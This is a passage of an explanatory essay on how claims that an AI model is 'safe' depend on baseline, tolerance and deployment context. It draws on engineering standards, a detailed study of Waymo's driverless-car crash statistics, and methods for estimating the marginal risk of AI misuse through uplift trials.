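# Safe compared with what: how the standard for a safe AI model depends on baseline, capability and deployment

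## What it means to call something safe

To call a product safe is to judge its risk, which engineers usually describe as the chance of a harm combined with its severity. Regulators make this judgement about medicines and aircraft, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now make it each time they decide whether to release a model. The judgement matters most for a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Such a model can write software, explain laboratory work and operate a computer on its own for very large numbers of people, and someone can use each of these abilities to cause harm.

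No model is free of risk, so a developer that calls one safe is claiming something more limited. The claim means little unless readers know how much risk the developer accepts, what it is comparing the model with, and who will use the model under what conditions. Engineers and philosophers worked out most of these ideas for ships, bridges and machinery, long before today's AI models.

### Absolute and relative safety

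The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson distinguished two concepts of safety in their 2006 article "Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk". Something is safe in the absolute sense only if it poses no risk, and in the relative sense if its risk is low enough to accept. A well-built staircase with a handrail is not safe in the absolute sense, because people fall on good stairs too, but in almost any house its risk is low enough to accept.

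The absolute concept appeals mostly to people who set goals. Some writers on aviation in the 1980s equated safety with the absence of accidents. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted the long-term aim that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic, and annual road deaths there fell from 541 that year to 221 in 2019. Cars also improved over those years, so the aim doesn't explain the whole decline. Road builders who aim for zero always have more to do. But the absolute concept is useless for judging a particular road, because every road would count as unsafe.

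People who write standards treat safety as relative. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is guidance from two international standards bodies for anyone drafting a product standard. It says that people commonly misunderstand "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when every product carries some risk. It recommends avoiding the word where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The US Supreme Court took a similar view in a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, where the leading opinion held that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk-free".

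It is less clear whether the public hears "safe" in the absolute sense. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that everyday speakers often use the word in comparative form, which they take as evidence against an all-or-nothing reading. This evidence is not conclusive, because people also say that one glass is emptier than another, and "empty" still has an absolute sense. Most speakers probably move between the absolute and relative senses of "safe" without noticing. If so, a company can call a model "safe" in the relative sense while many of its customers understand the word in the absolute sense.

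### The judgement inside the definitions

The best-known definition of relative safety comes from William Lowrance's 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk*: "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." Courses such as Tutorialspoint's *Engineering Ethics* still teach it. Harold Davis discussed the book in *Public safety*, a September 1976 editorial in *Physics Today*, and concluded from its definition that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety. Once they have made the risks known, the public or its representatives must decide whether to accept them.

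Later standards keep this structure but change the adjective. ISO and IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) groups ISO 26262 with other industrial standards that share an idea from safety science, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The International Civil Aviation Organization, as quoted by the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen, defines safety as the state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level".

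Without the word "tolerable", "unreasonable" or "acceptable", each definition would describe absolute safety. Measurement alone can't determine which risks are acceptable. An engineer may establish that a machine injures one operator in ten thousand each year, and the factory owner, the union and the insurer may still disagree about whether it is safe, even if they all have the facts right. For electrical energy storage systems, IEC adds that somebody has to define intolerable risk case by case. According to ISO and IEC, the tolerable level can depend on considerations such as social values, cost-effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. They also want standards writers to review the level as technology improves, so an unchanged product can stop being considered safe once there is an affordable way to make a safer one.

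Lowrance's wording has a weakness, because people accept risks partly for their benefits, and benefits do not seem to make anything safer. EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk* recounts the racing driver Mario Andretti's memory of years in which as many as six drivers died. The drivers knew the odds and accepted the risk, and there was no public outcry, but it would be odd to conclude that racing was safe. Similarly, people who fled slavery in the American South took a risk well worth taking, but nobody would call the journey safe.

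An AI model can be acceptable to release without being safe. A developer may argue that a model's benefits justify its risks, or that a rival would otherwise release something worse. These may be good reasons to accept a risk, but they don't reduce the danger that the model itself poses. It is clearer to call a model "safe" only when its risk is low by a stated standard, and "acceptable on balance" when the risk is higher but justified for other reasons.

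The definitions also leave open which harms count. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, asks "safe against what?" and uses bridges as an example. People hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses, but traditionally not if someone dives from it or throws objects at the boats below. ISO and IEC go further and require designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. They define harm as injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli show that in AI the word "safety" now also covers systemic injustice, threats to human existence and, at the milder end, effects on mental wellbeing. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is safe may have different harms in mind.

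### Why uncertainty counts as well as probability

Even if everyone agreed on the harms and on what level is tolerable, a low estimated probability would not establish that something is safe, because the estimate may be wrong. Hansson distinguishes risk in a narrow sense, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they know them poorly or not at all, or have not even thought of the outcome. Nearly every real decision involves uncertainty.

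Hansson's main example is a ship. The *Titanic*'s hull had sixteen watertight compartments, and four could flood without danger. People believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing modern plan for an unsinkable vessel. According to the analysis, the chance of sinking is extremely low, and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. He advises fitting the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may contain a mistake that could lead to disaster.

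Engineers habitually add barriers even when the calculated risk does not require them, and Möller, Hansson and Peterson treat this as evidence that uncertainty is part of the concept of safety. Möller had already objected in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that defining safety as the inverse of risk leaves out gaps in knowledge. An engineer who allows for mistakes in the calculation is allowing for uncertainty. A sceptic who replies that engineers add barriers because people make mistakes and a low probability is not zero therefore concedes most of the point.

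Suppose long inspection records show that one type of lift fails dangerously once in 5,000 years of service. The maker of a new type calculates one dangerous failure in 10,000 years but has no records yet. On the estimates alone, the new lift is twice as safe, but many sensible people would choose the old one. Frontier models resemble the new lift because each has only a short record when its developer must decide whether to release it, and some of its abilities may be discovered only later. ISO and IEC explain "safe" as protection from *recognized* hazards, which is a large restriction for a technology whose hazards people are still discovering.

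Combining probability with severity is also difficult. Risk analysts commonly multiply them to get an expected harm. Suppose one plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills five million people, and another has an even chance each year of an accident that kills twenty. The expected deaths are five a year for the first and ten for the second, so by this measure the first plant is safer. Many people would reasonably reject that ranking, because actual losses settle near the expected figure only over many independent repetitions, and catastrophes on that scale don't repeat often enough for losses to average out. The same problem applies to the most severe harms that people fear from AI.

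### The parts of a safety claim

Relative safety depends on how much risk is tolerable, what something is compared with and the context in which it is used. ISO/IEC Guide 51 covers all three. It defines tolerable risk, allows assessors to compare a product with similar products, and notes that employers can train workers and require protective equipment, while there may be no such control at home. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives a plainer example. In a care home, a humanoid robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

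A complete claim therefore has four parts: model M is safe in context C, compared with baseline B, at tolerance T. The baseline is the situation or system with which one compares M, and the choice of baseline can be contentious. If R stands for risk, the claim amounts to an inequality:

R(M, C) − R(B, C) ≤ T

In words, the risk with M exceeds the baseline risk by no more than T. Whoever sets T also specifies which harm it covers. A negative T means the risk with M must be lower than the baseline risk. If there is no baseline, the baseline term drops out and T becomes a fixed limit on the total risk with M.

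This example uses a household stepladder in place of an AI model. The figures below are invented and count injuries per 100,000 uses. In the first row, someone uses a sound ladder to change a bulb in a kitchen, would otherwise stand on a chair, and will accept at most one extra injury. Each later row changes one part of the safety claim.

| What changes | Risk with ladder | Risk in baseline | Difference | Tolerance | Verdict |
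|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting case) | 2 | 6 | −4 | +1 | Safe |
| M: the ladder has worn feet | 8 | 6 | +2 | +1 | Not safe |
| C: the user stands on a wet lawn | 12 | 9 | +3 | +1 | Not safe |
| B: a platform with a guard rail replaces the chair | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | +1 | Not safe |
| T: the buyer wants at least five fewer injuries | 2 | 6 | −4 | −5 | Not safe |

The ladder is sound and unchanged in three of the four reversals. People who disagree about its safety may agree on every figure and differ only over B or T, in which case further testing of the ladder would not resolve their disagreement.

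The inequality treats R as a known number, and Hansson's lifeboat example illustrates the danger of doing that. If the tester knew only that the sound ladder's figure was between 1 and 8, a cautious buyer would use 8. The difference from the chair would then be +2, and the ladder would fail in the kitchen as well.

### Absolute, marginal and residual risk

Three terms for amounts of risk recur in arguments about AI, and an example helps distinguish them. Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions about medication a year, and all harms are equally severe. Without safeguards, 50 answers a year would harm a patient. Routing every question about doses to a pharmacist reduces that number to 20. Before the chatbot, patients called a telephone line whose advice harmed 15 people per 100,000 questions.

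Absolute risk is the whole risk a system poses, without comparison to a baseline. For the hospital's chatbot, it is 50 harms a year before the hospital adds its safeguard and 20 afterwards. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, which here is 20. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the system and the risk in a stated baseline. The telephone line leads to 15 harms a year, so the chatbot's marginal risk compared with it is 20 − 15, or 5 extra harms a year. If patients had no telephone line and 40 of them a year came to harm by guessing, the same chatbot's marginal risk would be 20 − 40, or −20.

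Companies use these terms differently. Anthropic uses "absolute risk" for the risk that remains after safeguards, which others call residual risk. By that definition, the chatbot's absolute risk would be 20.

### From products to AI models

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from an AI model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting access and securing it against theft. Alignment is how reliably a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In an open-weights release, anyone can download the model, run it and modify it, which puts some safeguards beyond the developer's control. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding on training and release. Sixteen major developers agreed to publish such frameworks after government summits on AI in Britain and South Korea.

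*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management for frontier AI models in terms Lowrance would have recognised, as identifying risks, analysing them, and reducing them until they are acceptable. It also finds that safety practices for these models often fit poorly with established risk management.

Context is one place where the fit is poor. In traditional engineering, a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. McDermid and colleagues observe that AI companies' frameworks focus on what a model can do more than on where and how people will use it. Such a framework leaves C largely unspecified in the four-part claim.

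The car safety standard ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a component apart from any particular vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the rear only, and the analysis has to cover every arrangement. A general-purpose AI model can be used in far more ways than a motor can be placed in a car.

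## Choosing what to compare with: the case of driverless cars

Driverless cars are an unusually clear example of how much a safety claim depends on its baseline, the B in the four-part claim. Governments have counted human drivers' crashes and miles for decades, and one driverless fleet has now driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The developer of a new chatbot usually has no such record for either the chatbot or its baseline.

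### Five possible baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several baselines for AI models, including human performance, the developer's previous model and a world in which people have no AI model. Transport engineers often use the best existing system instead. The table shows what each baseline is useful for.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Data it needs |
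|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Does the system do the task with less harm than people do? | Harm rates for people doing the same task in the same conditions |
| The world without the technology | How much harm does the technology add or prevent overall? | An estimate of what people would otherwise have done |
| The best existing system | Does it match the safest option already in use? | Records of that system in comparable use |
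| The developer's previous system | Is the new version worse than the last one? | The same tests or records for both versions |
| A competitor's system | Does it add to the risk that a rival already creates? | Knowledge of the rival's abilities and safeguards |

Human performance and the world without the technology are different baselines, though they are easy to confuse. A driverless taxi may crash less often per mile than a human driver, but if its passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the trip probably adds risk. Uplift studies of AI models use the world without the technology as their baseline, because they measure how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it.

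Data that suit one baseline may be useless for another. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, pools crashes from all its software versions in its public statistics, because separating them would leave too few crashes per version. The statistics can therefore be used to compare its cars with human drivers, but not to compare this year's software with last year's.

### Two rules from the railways

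European railway engineers had to choose baselines long before driverless cars carried paying passengers. France uses a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". Haugen and Rausand explain in *Risk Assessment* that under this rule a new guided transport system must carry no more total risk than any equivalent existing system. In the inequality R(M, C) − R(B, C) ≤ T, B is the existing system and T is zero.

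"Globally" means that only the total risk counts. Suppose a new metro has platform doors, which prevent some falls onto the track but injure some passengers. The new metro passes if its total risk is no higher than the old one's, even though some passengers face a new danger.

The standard GAMAB sets depends on how safe the existing system is. EU rail law also lets a railway accept a risk by comparing it with a similar system, and van Veen (2014) points out in *Is it safe enough?* that this assumes the current situation is safe. That assumption is reasonable for European railways, where serious accidents are rare. It is much harder to defend for American roads, where crashes involving human drivers killed 32,719 people in 2013.

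Germany has used a different rule, called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). It starts with the rate of deaths from technological causes, broadly defined to include work, machines, transport and sport. In developed countries this rate is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, and the rule sets that minimum at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new transport system may add at most 5% of the minimum, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. In a city of a million people, that would be ten deaths a year.

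The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions. The 2013 road deaths come to about 10 per 100,000 Americans. Suppose a driverless fleet replaced every human driver and halved the deaths. It would easily pass GAMAB, but it would still kill about 5 people per 100,000 each year. If the regulator counted all of those as added deaths, the fleet would exceed the MEM limit five times over. If the regulator also subtracted the deaths that human drivers would have caused, the fleet would pass MEM too. So even a rule with a numerical limit requires someone to choose the baseline.

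### Positive risk balance

The usual rule for automated driving is "positive risk balance", which requires automated vehicles to cause less harm than human drivers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links the idea to the recommendations of a German ethics commission in 2017. The rule is close to GAMAB, with human driving as the existing system, but it requires an improvement where GAMAB allows equal risk.

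Engineers disagree about which human drivers a driverless car should be compared with. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) compares an automated vehicle with a state-of-the-art human-driven one. An industry white paper uses the average human driver, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The average driver is probably an easier standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking.

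The car and the human drivers also have to be compared on the same kinds of roads. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the UN and EU regulations it examines both use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation ties its criteria to the system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, but the UN regulation does not. Without that link, a developer could compare a car that drives only on motorways with humans who also have to deal with junctions, cyclists and parked vans.

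### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 841 fewer crashes. It counts a crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car, and regardless of who was at fault. The results vary by city:

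| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars have almost the same injury-crash rate in Los Angeles as in Atlanta, but the reduction relative to the human benchmark is 65% in one city and 87% in the other. Nearly all of that gap comes from the difference between the two cities' human benchmarks.

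Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, yet it would look twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles.

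The comparison has to account for severity because companies and people report different collisions. Waymo has to report even minor contact. In 41% of its reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour, and few people would call the police about that. The main comparison therefore covers injuries and airbag deployments, which are harder to overlook.

Human drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to a US government estimate, so the researchers raise the human injury rate by counting every 68 recorded crashes as 100. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, but Waymo's reduction would fall only from 82% to about 74%. The airbag figures use no such correction and also show an 82% reduction.

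The last adjustment is for location. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, their average is 3. A taxi fleet that drives three quarters of its miles there should be compared with a benchmark of 5. If the fleet's rate were 4, it would look worse than human drivers against the raw average but better against the benchmark weighted by where it drives. Waymo's researchers weight their benchmark this way, area by area. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the researchers can't adjust for time of day because their mileage data are annual averages.

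The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it can't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive taxi driver. The comparison could also depend on the age of the cars people drive. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from recent model years, so having newer cars explains very little of the gap.

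A US research body outside the company, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same cities. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, and in Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4% higher than the human one. These figures cover a different outcome and an earlier period from Waymo's own, so the two sets don't contradict each other. They suggest that the overall advantage is real and that its size depends a good deal on what one counts.

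None of this applies to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared two companies' early driverless operations in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human benchmark, and Cruise had significantly more. Both samples were small, at about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise. Most companies can't be ranked because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage.

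### What the mileage shows about deaths

Injury crashes are common enough to count, but deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles a claim about deaths would take. They used the human rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, a tester needs enough death-free miles that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of managing them:

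n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles is almost exactly that distance. But the formula applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the same test requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million.

Even a much safer fleet might fail the shorter test. Over 275 million miles, average human drivers would be involved in about 3 deaths, and a fleet with 80% fewer would average 0.6. Its chance of having no deaths, and so passing, is about 55%. If the test instead ran for 580 million miles, roughly twice the distance Waymo has covered, and allowed two deaths, the fleet's chance of passing would be about 87%.

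A smaller advantage takes far longer to demonstrate. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show it. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths if the rate were about the same as the human one. All these figures are rough for Waymo, because the human rate covers motorcycles, lorries and every type of road in the country, while Waymo's data come from city streets.

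Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and publishes no separate figure for them. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, it reports 95% fewer than the human benchmark, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. This is good evidence about severe crashes as a group but weaker evidence about deaths alone, since a technology could prevent most serious injuries and still have a rare fault that kills. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because these simulations recreate crashes that human drivers had, they are a poor way to find mistakes that no human driver makes.

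### Why a better average did not settle the matter

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May, and the problem recurred after Waymo took corrective steps. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.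 Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

The ban does not contradict the 82% figure, because that figure excludes freeways. In terms of the four-part claim, Waymo's evidence was for a different context from the one the department was judging.

Crash statistics also miss failures that do not end in a crash. Fortune's November 2026 article "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." reported that, by the company's account, the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A car that drives among road workers and happens to miss them does not add to the injury rate, and neither does a car that delays an ambulance. The Verge Today describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in the data companies must report to the federal government.

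People may drive into work zones too, perhaps more often than Waymo's cars do, but that would be hard to establish. The human benchmark comes from police crash reports, which don't include drivers who pass through a line of cones without hitting anything. The benchmark works well for comparing injuries, but it provides no human figure for this kind of error.

The department also had reasons to act without waiting for one. Driverless cars with the same software may well repeat each other's dangerous mistakes, and three of them had entered the same closure, whereas one human driver's mistake usually reveals little about the next driver. Authorities also take licences away from dangerous human drivers without first asking whether they are worse than average, and a fleet that keeps making the same mistake after a correction is similar.

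Driverless cars can also reduce total deaths while putting some people at greater risk. Suppose human drivers on some road network kill 100 people a year, 2 of them road workers, and a driverless fleet would kill 40, 8 of them road workers. Total deaths fall by 60%, so the fleet passes both GAMAB and positive risk balance. But four times as many road workers die, while deaths among everyone else fall from 98 to 32. Waymo's city data so far show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, but they don't measure the risk to workers on a freeway.

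Setting a separate limit for each such group can protect them, but it sometimes means rejecting a system that would save lives overall. I don't expect engineers to settle that trade-off by measurement. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* criticizes the white paper's definitions for seeming to give developers too much say in what counts as acceptable, although the definitions also mention legal and social criteria.

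Before Waymo releases a new version, it argues in a safety case that its cars are safe enough, meaning that they pose no unreasonable risk. After the release, it uses crash data to check whether the safety case was right, but it doesn't treat the crash comparison as proof that they are safe enough.

### How much safer people want driverless cars to be

Many people want much more than a small improvement on human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people for their 2019 article "How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?" They estimated that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles that were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. Waymo's injury-crash rate is between five and six times lower than its benchmark, so on that measure it would meet the level people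 would tolerate but fall far short of the level half of them hoped for.

People may also be comparing driverless cars with their own driving, rather than with the average that statisticians use. In a 2021 article on the psychology of these demands, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan traced them partly to people's high opinion of their own driving. Someone who believes they drive better than average would expect to be less safe in a car that only just beats the average. Some of these people overrate themselves, but many may well be right, because drunk and distracted drivers make the average worse.

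Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argue that waiting until driverless cars are nearly perfect would lead to more deaths. They modelled 500 possible futures, each with and without driverless cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of them. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in every future the researchers modelled, and in the short run in most of them.

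Most of the difference comes from time. Cars that arrive early have longer to replace human drivers, and they improve faster because they drive on more roads and in more kinds of weather. The baseline is the world without the technology, so the comparison counts the deaths that driverless cars could have prevented during each year of delay, which a comparison with only a perfect driver would leave out.

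The argument depends on the cars being better than human drivers when they arrive and improving with use. Cruise's early record in San Francisco shows that a company can put cars on the road before they are better than human drivers, and a regulator without mileage data may not find out. Kalra and Groves also acknowledge that a crash by even a relatively safe car could cause a backlash that stops the industry, which might lead to more deaths than a delay would. Kalra concluded that the right standard probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

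Regulators can also allow driverless cars on some roads but not others, an option that RAND's two scenarios don't include. Under California's order, Waymo can keep carrying passengers and gathering evidence on city streets, but its cars must stay off the state's freeways until it shows that it has fixed the problem with construction zones.

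## Measuring how much danger a model adds

Misuse of AI models is much harder to count than car crashes. Criminals hide what they do, and some of the harms that worry governments most, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help, have no history from which to calculate a rate. Developers also have to work out how much danger the model adds, because criminals already have search engines, textbooks and accomplices.

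Analysts of misuse usually look for the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a chatbot explains how to pick a common lock. The transcript looks alarming, but many online videos teach the same thing, and a burglar could force the door with a crowbar instead, so the chatbot may cause no additional burglaries. The marginal risk can also be higher than the transcripts suggest. A model that reveals no secrets may still spend hours correcting a beginner's mistakes, which a video can't do.

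### Six steps for finding the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security for this purpose. They wrote about models with open weights, which developers can't recall once people have downloaded them, but the method works for any model. The analyst goes through six steps:

1. Threat: say who would misuse the model, how they would do it and what resources they have.
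2. Existing risk: estimate the harm that such people already cause without the model.
3. Existing defences: describe what already limits that harm, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: find out whether the model adds harm that those defences would not stop.
5. Ease of new defences: judge how easily people could protect themselves against the added harm, perhaps with AI of their own.
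6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the answer depends on.

One example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away their passwords. The figures here are invented.

The threat is a group of fraudsters with little skill who target the staff of a hospital. They plan the fraud themselves and have a model write a personal email to each employee. Even without AI, they already send 10,000 emails a year. The hospital's email filter blocks 95% of these, so 500 reach the staff, and 4% of those, or 20, get a password. The login system then requires a code from the employee's phone, which stops the fraudsters nine times in ten. The existing risk is therefore two break-ins a year.

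To estimate the marginal risk, the hospital runs an experiment in which 6% of staff fall for emails written by the model, 1.5 times the rate for emails written without it. This result alone understates the risk, because the model also makes emails easier to write, and the fraudsters now send 40,000. The filter still blocks 95% of them because it looks mainly at senders and links. The fraudsters get 120 passwords and break in 12 times a year, up from 2, so the marginal risk is 10 break-ins a year.

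The hospital can respond by replacing the phone codes with physical security keys, which stop the fraudsters 99 times in 100.

| | No model, phone codes | Model, phone codes | No model, security keys | Model, security keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Emails that reach staff | 500 | 2,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Passwords stolen | 20 | 120 | 20 | 120 |
| Break-ins | 2 | 12 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

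With the new keys, the hospital has 1.2 break-ins a year, down from 2 before the model existed. A hospital with the same keys, facing fraudsters who don't have the model, would have only 0.2. The model therefore adds 1.2 − 0.2, or 1 break-in a year. Comparing the hospital with its own past gives 1.2 − 2, or −0.8, because that comparison also includes the effect of the new keys.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. If the model varied its wording enough that the filter blocked 90% of emails instead of 95%, the hospital with phone codes would suffer 24 break-ins instead of 12. An analyst who measured only how many employees fell for the emails would miss this increase.

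Kapoor and colleagues scored seven studies of misuse against their six steps and judged six of them incomplete. One was Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing (scam emails tailored to their recipients). It described the threat clearly, but Kapoor and colleagues found little analysis of how well email services and operating systems already stop such messages, and none of whether open models would help fraudsters get past these protections. They don't regard such studies as flawed. A study can show convincingly that a model writes good scam emails without showing whether more people lose money as a result.

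Marginal risk is not always low. Kapoor and colleagues found that it was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with photo editors, but open models let non-experts make them of specific people, and the available defences were weak. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low in early 2024, partly because defenders could run the same searches. They said this judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

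The 2024 judgement is out of date because models have improved so much since then. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't account for threats nobody has thought of. The method also depends heavily on its fourth step, where good evidence is expensive.

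### How an uplift trial works

The best evidence for that step comes from an uplift trial, which resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups. The control group does a task with ordinary resources, usually the internet, and the other group has the same resources plus the model. Graders then score everyone's work, ideally without knowing who had the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more able or more determined.

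Anthropic compares its models with the internet because it regards that as the most easily accessible alternative. Researchers often remove a model's safeguards for these trials so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The result then shows how much danger the model could add if its safeguards failed, which may be much more than it adds with them in place.

If p₀ is the share of the control group that succeeds and p₁ is the share that succeeds with the model, researchers can express the uplift in two ways:

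ratio = p₁ / p₀

absolute difference = p₁ − p₀

The ratio is popular because it gives a memorable figure, such as "twice as likely". But the same ratio can reflect very different increases in risk. The total number of successes also depends on how many people try, which a trial doesn't measure. If N₀ people would try without the model and N₁ with it, the number of extra successes is N₁p₁ − N₀p₀. A trial would find the same ratio in all three invented cases below.

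| Case | People who try | Success without model | Success with model | Ratio | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success is rare | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 1 |
| Success is common | 1,000 | 30% | 60% | 2 | 300 |
| Success is rare, and the model attracts more people | 1,000 without it, 10,000 with it | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 19 |

In the last case, most of the extra harm comes from the 9,000 newcomers, some of whom might never have tried if the task had looked difficult. The added danger also depends on how much harm each success does. One extra success among a thousand attempts would make little difference in credit card fraud, but it would be a disaster if each success killed thousands of people.

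Some researchers use an odds ratio instead, which readers can easily mistake for a ratio of success rates. Odds are successes divided by failures. If the success rate rises from 50% to 80%, people are 1.6 times as likely to succeed, but the odds rise from 1 to 4, so the odds ratio is 4.

### What the biology trials have found

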